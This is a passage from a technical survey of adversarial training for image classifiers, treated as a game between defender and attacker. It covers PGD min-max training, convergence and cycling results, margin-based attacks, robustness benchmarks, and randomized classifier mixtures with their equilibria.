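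This is a Stackelberg game in which the defender leads with θ and the attacker follows with the worst δ for each picture. It is zero-sum because the attacker raises the same L that the defender lowers. Mądry and colleagues use the vocabulary of robust optimisation, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. If the max were outside the min, the attacker would have to commit first. That version matters mainly for classifiers that choose at random.

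If the defender can bring ρ(θ) near zero, no attack within S fools the network on more than a few pictures. This includes attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the formula contains the maximum over all allowed changes. The guarantee does not cover changes outside S, and it depends on finding the true maximum.

### One round of training

Each round starts with a batch of training pictures. For each picture the computer looks for a bad δ by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

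$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel. The attack moves each pixel by α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and took 7 steps of size 2 from a random starting point. A pixel with value 100 may therefore end anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it goes to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

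The computer then treats the altered pictures as ordinary training data and changes θ a little to lower the loss on them. This looks like a mistake, because the attacker's best δ depends on θ and will change when θ does. A theorem by John Danskin explains why it can be correct. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ. If g is smooth in θ and exactly one δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

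When θ changes slightly, the best attack δ may also shift slightly, but the defender can ignore that shift because a small change in δ at a maximum has almost no effect on the loss.

When several attacks tie for worst, stepping against the gradient at one of them can raise φ. Mądry and colleagues had drawn the corollary that a step at any of the worst attacks lowers φ, and *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. To illustrate the problem, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both at 0, and the attacker has two options, one causing a loss of 1 + u and the other a loss of 1 − 2u + v. Both losses are 1. Training on the first attack alone lowers u by some t, which raises the second loss to 1 + 2t, so the worst case gets worse however small t is. Lowering u by t and v by 3t would have lowered both losses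 to 1 − t.

The theorem also requires the attack to have found a true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a point short of the maximum can yield a zero gradient, and then training stops even though a damaging attack exists. Nobody can confirm that PGD has found the maximum for a neural network, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues instead tested the attack by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. They also reported that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

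### What a weak attack teaches

The one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient. It takes far less computation than PGD, and earlier defenders had trained on it. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in different ways and measured its accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Untouched pictures | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
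|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on the one-step attack did better on pictures altered by that attack than on untouched ones, but it got every picture wrong under PGD. The one-step attack produces a narrow range of alterations, and the network had learned to recognise them. In the Stackelberg game, the defender had prepared for a follower who replies badly. Its low training loss did not reveal this weakness, because it averaged the losses caused by the one-step attack, which were well below the true maximum.

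Accuracy measured against any particular attack is only an upper limit on accuracy against the best response. The network trained on PGD scored 56.1, 50.0 and 45.8 percent against attacks of 1, 7 and 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues called the last figure "still far from satisfactory".

Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were much better. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.3, the network scored 98.8 percent on untouched digits and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack they ran. They found that training had reduced the first layer to a few threshold filters, which output nothing for a pixel below some level and so cancel small changes to dark pixels. When they built such filters by hand into networks without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test picture. The trained network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

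Robust classification also takes a larger network. The boundary between two classes must be more complicated because it has to stay clear of a box around each picture instead of a single point. Some small networks that could learn the task from ordinary pictures labelled everything as the same class when trained against PGD.

### A feature that flips for ever

In the repeated spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the two sides kept adapting to each other without settling. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that the same can happen in adversarial training, even for a linear classifier. They treat training as alternating best responses, in which the attacker chooses the alterations that most harm the current model and the learner then fits the best model to the altered data.

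Take a single feature x. Every input with label +1 has x = 0.5, every input with label −1 has x = −0.5, and the attacker may shift x by up to 1. The classifier answers with the sign of wx, and the learner picks the weight w that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\,x)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

on the data it has just seen. The first term penalises wrong and barely correct answers, and the second penalises large weights. The two classes mirror each other, so it is enough to follow the inputs with label +1.

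| Round | Attacker's shift | Feature after the shift | Learner's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

The attacker's first move pushes each class across zero. The feature still predicts the label perfectly, but with the opposite sign, so the learner reverses the sign of its weight. The attacker's best shift against a negative weight is in the other direction, which makes the feature look even more informative than it originally was, and the learner reverses the sign again. Each weight in the table is the best possible for its own round's data but misclassifies every input after the attacker's next shift.

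The game does have an equilibrium. The attacker shifts each input by only 0.5, to zero, where the feature carries no information, and the learner sets w = 0. The learner cannot gain by changing, because any other weight adds a penalty and predicts nothing. The attacker cannot gain either, because no shift matters when the weight is zero. A defender who solves the min-max problem directly arrives at the same place. The worst-case loss for a weight w is

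$$1-0.5\,w+|w|+\tfrac12 w^2$$

and its minimum is 1, at w = 0. An attacker who had to commit first could also force a loss of exactly 1 by shifting everything to zero. The duality gap is zero, so the order of commitment costs the defender nothing here. The cycling has a different cause, which is that the learner fits the shifted data as if the attacker would never move again, while the min-max defender allows for the attacker's reply.

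Balcan and colleagues prove this for any number of features that are independent given the label and have opposite means in the two classes. They call a feature non-robust if its mean is no larger than the attack budget. When the classifier and attacker take turns best-responding, a non-robust feature's weight never has the same sign two rounds in a row, though it may drop to zero. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on weights, training never converges. All equilibria have the same classifier, which puts no weight on non-robust features.

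Their synthetic test had one feature that was correct 70 percent of the time and that the attacker could not corrupt, plus a great many weak features with means of 0.01, against an attack budget of 0.02. Alternating training reached 100 percent accuracy on clean data and 0 percent under attack. Substituting the formula for the attacker's best reply into the objective and then minimising it gave 70 percent on both. In a test with a linear classifier on handwritten zeros and ones, with a budget of 64 out of 255, this direct method reached about 80 percent accuracy under attack by the tenth round, compared with about 20 percent for alternating training.

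How far this applies to real networks depends on how completely the learner responds in each round. When Balcan and colleagues let the learner take only one gradient step between attacks, the two methods did about equally well. The alternating method's robust accuracy was 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. One reason is that, by Danskin's theorem, a single small step on freshly attacked data is a step on the min-max objective itself, while many steps on the same data bring the learner close to a full best response to an outdated attack. The loop of Mądry and colleagues attacks afresh before each update, which makes it less prone to this problem. The direct method can't be used on neural networks because it needs a formula for the worst attack, which exists only for simple models such as linear ones.

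### Two players with two different losses

Both players in the training objective optimize cross-entropy as a substitute for classification error, which is what they care about. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution is safe for the defender but unsafe for the attacker.

The classification error on an input is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump and gives no direction to move in. Trainers therefore use a surrogate, a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms is one such loss, because a network that errs has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, which makes the loss at least 1. A defender who lowers the surrogate also lowers an upper bound on the error, but an attacker who raises it raises only that bound,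 and the error may stay at 0.

In an example adapted from Robey and colleagues, there are ten classes and the attacker can produce one of two outputs. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09, and each of the remaining eight 0.10, so its answer is correct and the loss is 3.18. In the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so its answer is wrong but the loss is only 1.03. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first and wrongly concludes that the picture cannot be attacked. This can happen only with three or more classes, because with two, a higher cross-entropy always means a smaller lead for the correct class.

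Their remedy gives the attacker its own objective. For each wrong class j, the negative margin is the score of class j minus the score of the correct class y:

$$M_\theta(x,y)_j=f_\theta(x)_j-f_\theta(x)_y$$

A positive value means that the network prefers j to the correct answer. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, now at the attack η* that maximises the margin:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y} M_\theta(x+\eta,y)_j$$

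The margin changes smoothly, and maximising it is equivalent to maximising the error. If the largest margin is positive, the attack has succeeded. If it is zero or less, no attack within the budget exists. In the ten-class example, with probabilities as scores, the largest margin is −0.01 for the first output and 0.02 for the second, so the attacker correctly chooses the second. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the players now optimise different quantities, but their underlying interests are as opposed as before. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, by contrast, the email senders partly share the provider's goals.

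The attack, which Robey and colleagues call the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), searches once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On nine networks from a public leaderboard, BETA with 30 steps and one start came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs 100 steps with five restarts. An existing targeted attack with the same 30 steps did equally well, so BETA's advantage is its simplicity.

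Training against BETA mainly changed how networks behaved late in training. Networks trained on PGD tend to reach their best robust accuracy shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then lose some of it, a pattern called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with each method. Under 10-step PGD, the version trained on PGD fell from 46.7 percent at its best to 39.9 percent at the end, while the version trained on 10-step BETA fell from 45.7 to 45.4 percent. Under a stronger attack, the best versions scored 44.4 and 44.3 percent, respectively. The correct objective therefore prevented most of the decline but did not raise the peak, which early stopping can already preserve. On this evidence, the flaw in the theory has a modest practical effect.

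The defender's half of the argument is also less settled than the attacker's. Lowering an upper bound on the error does not guarantee reaching the lowest possible error. Robey and colleagues cite claims that no convex surrogate has this guarantee for linear models when an attacker is present, and they also cite a later paper that disputes those claims. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also change the attacker's loss, replacing it with a lower bound on the error that they obtain by reflecting the surrogate about the origin. This lets them prove that the inner PGD loop converges for two-layer networks, which Mądry and colleagues had to support by experiment.

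### Robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Robey and colleagues took their networks, scores every defense with AutoAttack so that defenders cannot choose an easy attack. The top CIFAR-10 network they tested, from 2023, scored 70.7 percent at the same budget of 8 out of 255. The 45.8 percent of 2017 was measured with 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the real gain is somewhat larger than the difference between the two scores. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) added 3 points, for a score of about 74 percent, by training a larger network with more computing power and choosing its artificially generated training pictures for quality. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported a further improvement from a filter, added after training, that blocks small variations in a network's internal features.

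People agree with the original label on only about 90 percent of the attacked pictures, because the attack changed the rest so much that the label no longer fits. A perfect classifier would therefore score about 90 percent on this test. The scaling study estimates that reaching that score with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading chips, even with unlimited data.

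### A guarantee without a list of attacks

All these scores come from known attacks, and a new attack could lower them. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a training method with a proof that covers every attack within the budget, for data that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If an attacker can move an input a straight-line distance of at most r, the attack can change the classifier's answer only when the input lies within r of the boundary between the classes. The paper considers classifiers for which the probability that an input lies within r of the boundary is at most Kr, for every r. Its algorithm produces a classifier for which this probability is at most a constant times Kr, and whose ordinary error exceeds that of the best classifier of this kind by at most a chosen margin γ.

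A natural first attempt, similar to adversarial training, would fit a polynomial P to the labels, as earlier learning algorithms do. It would also require the gap between P's largest and smallest values within distance r of an input to be small on average. The classifier would then answer 1 wherever P(x) ≥ t, for a random threshold t between 0 and 1. An input is open to attack only if t falls between those two values, which is unlikely when they are close together. The training procedure draws t once and the classifier keeps it, so the attacker may know it. The inner problem is again the obstacle, because finding the largest and smallest values of a polynomial in a ball is NP-hard.

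Lange and colleagues avoid that search by giving the polynomial one more input, a, which stands roughly for distance. They look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla_x Q(x,a)\rVert\le\partial_a Q(x,a)$$

If this holds everywhere, raising a by some amount increases Q at least as much as moving x by the same distance could. Q(x, r) is then at least as large as any value of Q(·, 0) within distance r of x, and Q(x, −r) is no larger than any of those values. The difference between Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) therefore limits what the attacker can achieve, and no one has to find the worst attack. The condition is convex, which makes the search for Q tractable. The algorithm enforces the condition only on average, then smooths Q to repair the places where the condition fails.

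The algorithm is very slow. With d input dimensions, its running time is d raised to a power of about K²/γ² when Kr is no larger than about γ. To guarantee that total error under attack is within a constant times Kr of the best classifier's ordinary error, the power is about 1/r². A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so if r were 0.1 and the power exactly 100, the algorithm would need more than 10³⁴⁸ steps. Lange and colleagues cite lower bounds suggesting that, for a broad family of algorithms, the dependence on K cannot be much better even without the robustness requirement. Photographs are also not Gaussian, and the extension to a wider family of distributions depends on an unproved assumption.

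## Classifiers that choose at random, and equilibria in mixed strategies

Adversarial training produces a single network, which the attacker can study before choosing an attack. In a finite zero-sum game, a player who can randomize loses nothing by committing first. In two papers, from 2020 and 2021, a group based at Université Paris-Dauphine asked whether this also holds when the player chooses among infinitely many classifiers.

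### Two coins

In the three-point example from Meunier and colleagues, half of the inputs are at 0 with the label −1, a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, both with the label +1. The attacker may move each input by up to 1. The classifier f₁ answers +1 only to the left of −1/2 and has an adversarial risk of 1. The classifier f₂ answers +1 only to the right of 1/2, so by symmetry its adversarial risk is also 1.

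Now suppose the defender flips a fair coin for each input to choose between f₁ and f₂. The attacker knows that the coin is fair but can't see how it lands. Moving an input from 0 to −1 fools only f₁, moving it to +1 fools only f₂, and no point within reach fools both, so attacks on inputs at 0 work half the time. Attacks on inputs at −1 and +1 always work, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers. The adversarial risk is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4.

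This is not an equilibrium if the attacker sends every input at 0 to the same place. If they all go to +1, a defender who finds out can use f₁ every time, label them correctly and cut the risk to 1/2. So the attacker also has to randomize, sending each input at 0 to −1 or +1 with equal probability. Then f₁, f₂ and every mixture of the two have a risk of 3/4, so the defender can't gain by switching. The attacker can't either, since both directions work equally well against a defender who flips a fair coin.

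The table gives the defender's loss when both sides play as well as they can, depending on who may randomize and who commits first.

| Who may randomize | Defender commits first | Attacker commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1/2 |
| Defender only | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Attacker only | 1 | 3/4 |
| Both | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The coin helps whichever player goes first, and the order of moves stops mattering only when both players have one.

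The example depends on the defender being limited to f₁ and f₂. A classifier that always answers −1 is wrong on exactly the inputs labelled +1, wherever the attacker moves them, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move all the inputs to 0, where the two labels are then equally common. A defender who can use this classifier therefore does not need to randomize.

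### A price on moving inputs

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a more general game with two labels. The defender may use any classifier that outputs the sign of a continuous function, and inputs of either label can occur anywhere. The attacker chooses a rule φ that moves each input by at most ε and can treat the two labels differently.

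If moving inputs carries no penalty, this game can have a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, but only because the attacker makes some moves that achieve nothing. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and inputs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 for the label −1 and on +2 for the label +1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. If the defender puts the boundary at 0 and the attacker shifts every input by 1 towards the other class, the centres move to −1 and +1. The best boundary is still 0, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. Many of the shifts don't affect whether the classifier is right. An input with the label +1 at 3 moves to 2 and still gets the right label, while one at −0.5 moves to −1.5 and still gets the wrong one. Without these shifts, though, the defender would want to change its answers near 0.

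Pinot and colleagues therefore charged the attacker a price. If h is the classifier, the attacker now maximises

$$R_{adv}(h,\varphi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\varphi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

The penalty Ω is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance it moves them. It represents limited computing power or the risk of detection. When Ω is the share of inputs moved, a new error adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and each move subtracts λ. The attacker then moves an input only if the classifier labels it correctly and the boundary is within reach.

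With either penalty and any λ in this range, no pure equilibrium exists. Take any classifier h and the strip of points on its +1 side that lie within ε of the boundary. The attacker's best reply moves every input labeled +1 in the strip across the boundary. It leaves the inputs labeled −1 there alone, because h already gets them wrong. After the attack, the strip holds only inputs labeled −1, but h answers +1 there, so the defender would do better to answer −1. So no classifier is a best response to its own best attack. In the bell-curve example, the defender would reverse its answers between −1 and 1, much as the learner in Balcan and colleagues' example kept reversing the sign of its weight.

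The argument does not apply when the same label is more likely at every possible input. The defender can then always predict that label, so the attacker has nothing to gain from moving any input and leaves them all in place. These two strategies form a pure equilibrium.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defense, because training a network on the best attack against it always makes some other attack the best one. This is a good reason not to stop after one round, but it does not count against the min-max objective. That objective is to find the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss, which need not be a best response to any particular attack.

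### What a second classifier adds

The second theorem of Pinot and colleagues shows how to improve on any deterministic classifier h₁ that has a boundary. The method is to use a mixture that, for each input, applies h₁ with probability p and h₂ with probability 1 − p, where h₂ is the classifier that does best against the best attack on h₁. If the attacker is penalised λ for each input moved and p is larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the mixture has a strictly lower penalised risk than h₁, even when the attacker designs a new attack against the mixture.

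In the proof, h₂ differs from h₁ only in the strip on the +1 side of the boundary, where it outputs −1. The change affects four groups of inputs. The table shows the attacker's payoff from each input, minus the penalty for any move.

| Inputs | Against h₁ | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Label +1, in the strip | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Label −1, in the strip | 1 | p |
| Label +1, beyond the strip but within ε of it | 0 | 0 |
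| Label −1, on the other side, within ε of the boundary | 1 − λ | p − λ |

The defender gains 1 − p on each input in the second and fourth rows, because inputs labeled −1 in the strip are now sometimes classified correctly, and moving other such inputs into the strip sometimes fails. Inputs in the third row used to be safe, but the attacker can now move them into the strip, where h₂ will misclassify them with probability 1 − p. That probability is smaller than the penalty λ, so the attack isn't worth making.

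The proof therefore needs the penalty, but the penalty also limits how much the theorem guarantees. With λ = 0.1, the defender must use h₁ more than 90 percent of the time. In the bell-curve example, about 7.9 percent of inputs fall in the second and fourth rows, so the mixture lowers the attacker's score of 14.5 percent by less than 0.8 percentage points. The guaranteed gain approaches zero as λ does. Pinot and colleagues say that the gain depends on h₁ and on the data, and they do not give a lower bound.

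They also compare the mixture with adversarial training in a drawing with a few points. Eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Moving the boundary, as adversarial training does, prevents five of them but allows four new ones, so seven succeed. Flipping a fair coin to choose between the original classifier and its counterpart halves the success rate of six of the original eight attacks but allows three new ones that work half the time, so an average of 6.5 succeed.

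### Letting the attacker mix as well

Pinot and colleagues could not say whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomize, because their game does not meet the conditions of the standard theorems. Meunier and colleagues answered the question for the game without a price on moves. They let the attacker choose, for each input, a probability distribution over the points within distance ε, while the label stays the same. Applied to all inputs, these choices turn the original data distribution P into a new distribution Q. If A is the set of every Q that the attacker can produce in this way, then

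$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(\mu)=\max_{Q\in A}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q,\ \theta\sim\mu}\big[l(\theta,(x,y))\big]$$

The left side is the ordinary adversarial risk. The two sides are equal because the attacker gains nothing by randomizing against a mixture μ that it already knows. The new form is useful because the attacker's choices now make up a set with convenient properties.

The expected loss is linear in each player's choice. If the attacker uses one distribution half the time and another the other half, the expected loss is the average of the two losses, and the same is true for the defender. The set A is also convex, since a mixture of two permitted attacks is a permitted attack.

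A is also compact, meaning that any sequence of permitted attacks has a subsequence that converges to a permitted attack. This is because no input may move further than ε, so the attacks in a sequence cannot drift off to infinity, and a limit of moves of length at most ε also has length at most ε.

Finally, the loss cannot drop at a limit, so a classifier that errs on a sequence of points approaching x also errs at x. This is true of the 0-or-1 loss for any network with continuous output, as long as a score of exactly zero, which favours neither label, counts as an error.

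A minimax theorem by the mathematician Ky Fan then applies. It requires the maximising player's set to be convex and compact, but the minimising player's set only has to be convex. The result is

$$\inf_\mu\ \max_{Q\in A}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q,\mu}[l]\;=\;\max_{Q\in A}\ \inf_\mu\ \mathbb{E}_{Q,\mu}[l]$$

The duality gap is zero whatever the family of classifiers, however large the networks in it are.

The attacker's side of the equation has a maximum, but the defender's side has only an infimum, a value that mixtures can approach but may never reach. For example, suppose that half of the inputs are at 0 with the label −1, and the other half are spread evenly between 2 and 3, excluding 2 itself, with the label +1. The attacker's budget is 1, and the defender may use any classifier that answers +1 above some threshold and −1 below it. The attacker can move the first group up to 1 and the second group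 down to points just above 1. A threshold at 1 + t, for a small positive t, classifies the first group correctly and errs on a share t of the second, so its adversarial risk is t/2. The defender can make this risk arbitrarily small, but at t = 0 the inputs moved to 1 are exactly on the threshold and count as errors, so the risk jumps to 1/2. The infimum is therefore zero, but no threshold or mixture of thresholds reaches it.

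An approximate equilibrium exists in every case. For any δ above zero, the defender can find a mixture whose adversarial risk is within δ of the infimum. If the defender plays this mixture and the attacker plays the Q that is best when the attacker commits first, neither can gain more than δ by changing. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers, or if the family of classifiers is compact and the loss never jumps up at a limit. The 0-or-1 loss can jump up at a limit, as the threshold example shows.

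The theorem does not imply that a mixture beats the best deterministic classifier. In the three-point problem, the gap is zero when the defender has only f₁ and f₂, and choosing between them by coin flip lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4. The gap is also zero when the defender can use the classifier that always answers −1, but then randomizing gains nothing.

### Attacks made before the classifier is known

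On the right side of the equation, the attacker fixes Q without seeing the classifier, and the defender then picks the best classifier for data with that distribution. According to the theorem, the best attack prepared this way forces as high a loss as an attack tailored to the defender's optimal mixture, and every other classifier in the family has at least that loss against it. In the three-point game with f₁ and f₂, an attacker who moves the inputs at 0 left or right at random causes a loss of 3/4 without knowing which classifier the defender uses.

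Pinot and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They relate the problem in which the attacker moves first to transferable attacks, which are alterations that fool many different classifiers. Their "no free lunch for transferable attacks" result is that an attack meant for every classifier does worse than one tailored to a single classifier.

Pinot and colleagues compare the prepared attack with one tailored to a deterministic classifier, while Meunier and colleagues compare it with one tailored to the optimal mixture. In the three-point game, an attack tailored to a deterministic classifier causes a loss of 1 and the prepared attack 3/4, so the attacker gains by knowing whether it faces f₁ or f₂. An attack tailored to the optimal mixture causes a loss of at most 3/4, so the attacker gains nothing by learning the strategy of a defender who randomizes optimally.

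The derivation of the "no free lunch" result also has a gap. It uses the absence of a pure equilibrium to conclude that the defender's loss is strictly higher when the defender commits first. This follows only if each player has an optimal strategy to commit to, which the paper does not prove.

To prepare the best attack, the attacker must know how the inputs are distributed and which classifiers the defender could use. In practice, an attacker can often do without this knowledge by preparing the attack on a similar network of its own. Meunier and colleagues point out that adversarial examples transfer easily from one model to another. If the same altered picture fools every network in the mixture, drawing one of them at random achieves nothing. The same follows from Vorobeychik and Li's formula for two spam filters, in which the benefit of switching between the filters is proportional to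 how often they disagree. A defender who wants a useful mixture therefore has to train its networks to fail on different attacks.

### Computing a good mixture

In the simplest case, the defender already has L trained classifiers and only has to choose the probability of using each one. Meunier and colleagues' algorithm starts from equal probabilities and improves them in rounds. In each round, it finds the worst attack on the current mixture and calculates every classifier's loss under that attack. It then subtracts from each probability an amount proportional to that classifier's loss, and replaces the results with the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

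Suppose the defender in the three-point game is using f₁ with probability 0.7. The worst attack moves the inputs at 0 to −1, where f₁ misclassifies them. This gives f₁ a loss of 1 and f₂ a loss of 1/2, so the algorithm shifts some probability from f₁ to f₂. Once f₂ has more than half the probability, the attacker moves the inputs the other way, and the algorithm shifts probability back to f₁. Because each shift is small, the probabilities settle close to 1/2.

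If M is the largest possible loss and each attack is accurate to within δ, then after T rounds the best mixture found is within

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum. With two classifiers, perfect attacks and a maximum loss of 1, it takes 80,000 rounds to guarantee a result within 0.01. The guarantee also presupposes a way to find the worst attack on a mixture, which is usually an NP-hard problem.

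The second algorithm avoids the search for a worst attack by smoothing the maximum. Write ℓ(x′) for the mixture's expected loss at the point x′. In place of the largest value of ℓ within the budget, the algorithm uses

$$\tau\,\log\Big(\operatorname{average}_{x'}\ e^{\,\ell(x')/\tau}\Big)$$

It estimates the average from m randomly chosen points. A small τ brings the formula close to the true maximum. If ℓ is 1 on a tenth of the permitted points and 0 on the rest, the true maximum is 1, and the formula gives 0.16 for τ = 1, 0.77 for τ = 0.1 and 0.98 for τ = 0.01. But a small τ also makes the sampling error worse. Meunier and colleagues' bound on this error contains the factor e^(M/τ), which is about 10⁴³ when M is 1 and τ is 0.01, so the bound is of little use for the small values of τ that one would want.

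They tested both algorithms on points in a plane, with ten randomly generated linear classifiers. The centres of the two classes were 3 apart, and the best mixture beat the best deterministic classifier whenever the attack budget was larger than 2. For neural networks, they replaced the fixed list with a heuristic that has no guarantee. It alternates between training the networks on attacks against the current mixture and adjusting the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, they reported accuracy under attack a little over one point higher than with ordinary adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and twelve times as long with four.

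Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, wanted a method that adjusts the networks and their probabilities together and provably approaches an equilibrium. Their algorithm, Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), keeps a small set of networks. In each round it does the following:

1. It takes a training step on each network, using the current attacked pictures.
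2. It multiplies each network's probability by e^(−ηc), where c is the network's loss and η a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Networks with lower losses gain probability.
3. It draws new attacked pictures at random. The probability density of drawing x′ is proportional to e^(ℓ(x′)/τ), where ℓ(x′) is now the expected loss averaged over the mixtures from all rounds so far.

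The third step uses projected gradient descent with random noise added at each step, so it takes about as much computation as an ordinary attack. Fictitious play, an old idea in game theory, means playing against the average of the opponent's past play, which keeps the attacker from responding only to the latest mixture.

Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of FRAT, with continuous time and a continuum of networks for the defender, converges to an equilibrium. After time T, the distance from equilibrium is roughly proportional to 1/T. To get this rate, they have training change the networks' weights at a speed of about 1/T², so the weights hardly move during the run. The convergence comes almost entirely from the second step, which shifts probability towards good networks in a starting collection that covers every possible setting of the weights. The actual program has two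 to four networks and relies on training to improve them, so the proof does not explain why it works. The bound on the distance from equilibrium also grows with the number of weights in a network, and the proof assumes a smooth loss, which excludes the 0-or-1 loss.

Evidence for the program itself therefore has to come from experiments. On a small two-dimensional problem, FRAT did better than all five alternatives, by a wide margin once the budget exceeded 2.5. The two algorithms that Meunier and colleagues had proved to work came last, behind adversarial training of a single classifier. Those two algorithms could only choose probabilities for 20 randomly generated classifiers, which were too poor for any mixture of them to do well.

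The next table gives CIFAR-10 results from Xie and colleagues, who attacked each classifier with two gradient attacks from 2020, adapted to mixtures.

| Training method | Networks | Untouched pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 80.6% | 47.6% |
| Heuristic of Meunier and colleagues | 2 | 79.6% | 47.3% |
| Heuristic of Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2% | 47.3% |
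| FRAT | 2 | 81.1% | 48.5% |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6% | 49.4% |

The one-point gain from the earlier heuristic disappeared in this comparison. FRAT with four networks gained 1.8 points over a single network, a small improvement for more than four times the computation (3.19 seconds per training step instead of 0.72). As always, the scores under attack are only upper limits.

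## When a deterministic classifier does just as well

Pinot and colleagues proved that a mixture of classifiers can improve on any deterministic classifier that has a boundary. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the game between a two-label classifier and its attacker has an equilibrium in which the defender uses one deterministic classifier, so this defender gains nothing by randomizing. The two theorems are compatible because they describe different games. Pinot and colleagues' attacker is penalized for moving inputs, while Pydi and Jog's can move them without penalty. Pydi and Jog also let the defender give the label +1 to any region of the input space, while a real defender chooses from a limited family, such as linear classifiers or neural networks of a certain size. Both theorems assume two labels. With three or more, randomizing can help even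 if the attacker isn't penalized and the defender can use any classifier.

### What hiding the draw is worth

Hiding the draw can bring a mixture's loss below the average of its members' adversarial risks. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, measure the difference with a quantity they call the matching penny gap, after the game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. For an input x with label y and a mixture μ, the gap is

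$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=\mu\{h:\ h(x')\ne y\ \text{for some}\ x'\ \text{within}\ \varepsilon\ \text{of}\ x\}\;-\;\sup_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mu\{h:\ h(x')\ne y\}$$

The first term is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool if it saw the draw. The second is the highest probability of success that a single move can achieve without seeing it. Averaged over all inputs, the first term is the average risk of the classifiers and the second is the risk of the mixture, which gives

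$$R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R^{\varepsilon}_{adv}(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi_\mu(x,y)\big]$$

So the risk of a mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the expected gap. In the three-point example, the average risk of f₁ and f₂ is 1. If a fair coin picks between them, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 on the inputs at 0, where no move fools both classifiers, and zero on the rest. Half of the inputs are at 0, so the expected gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

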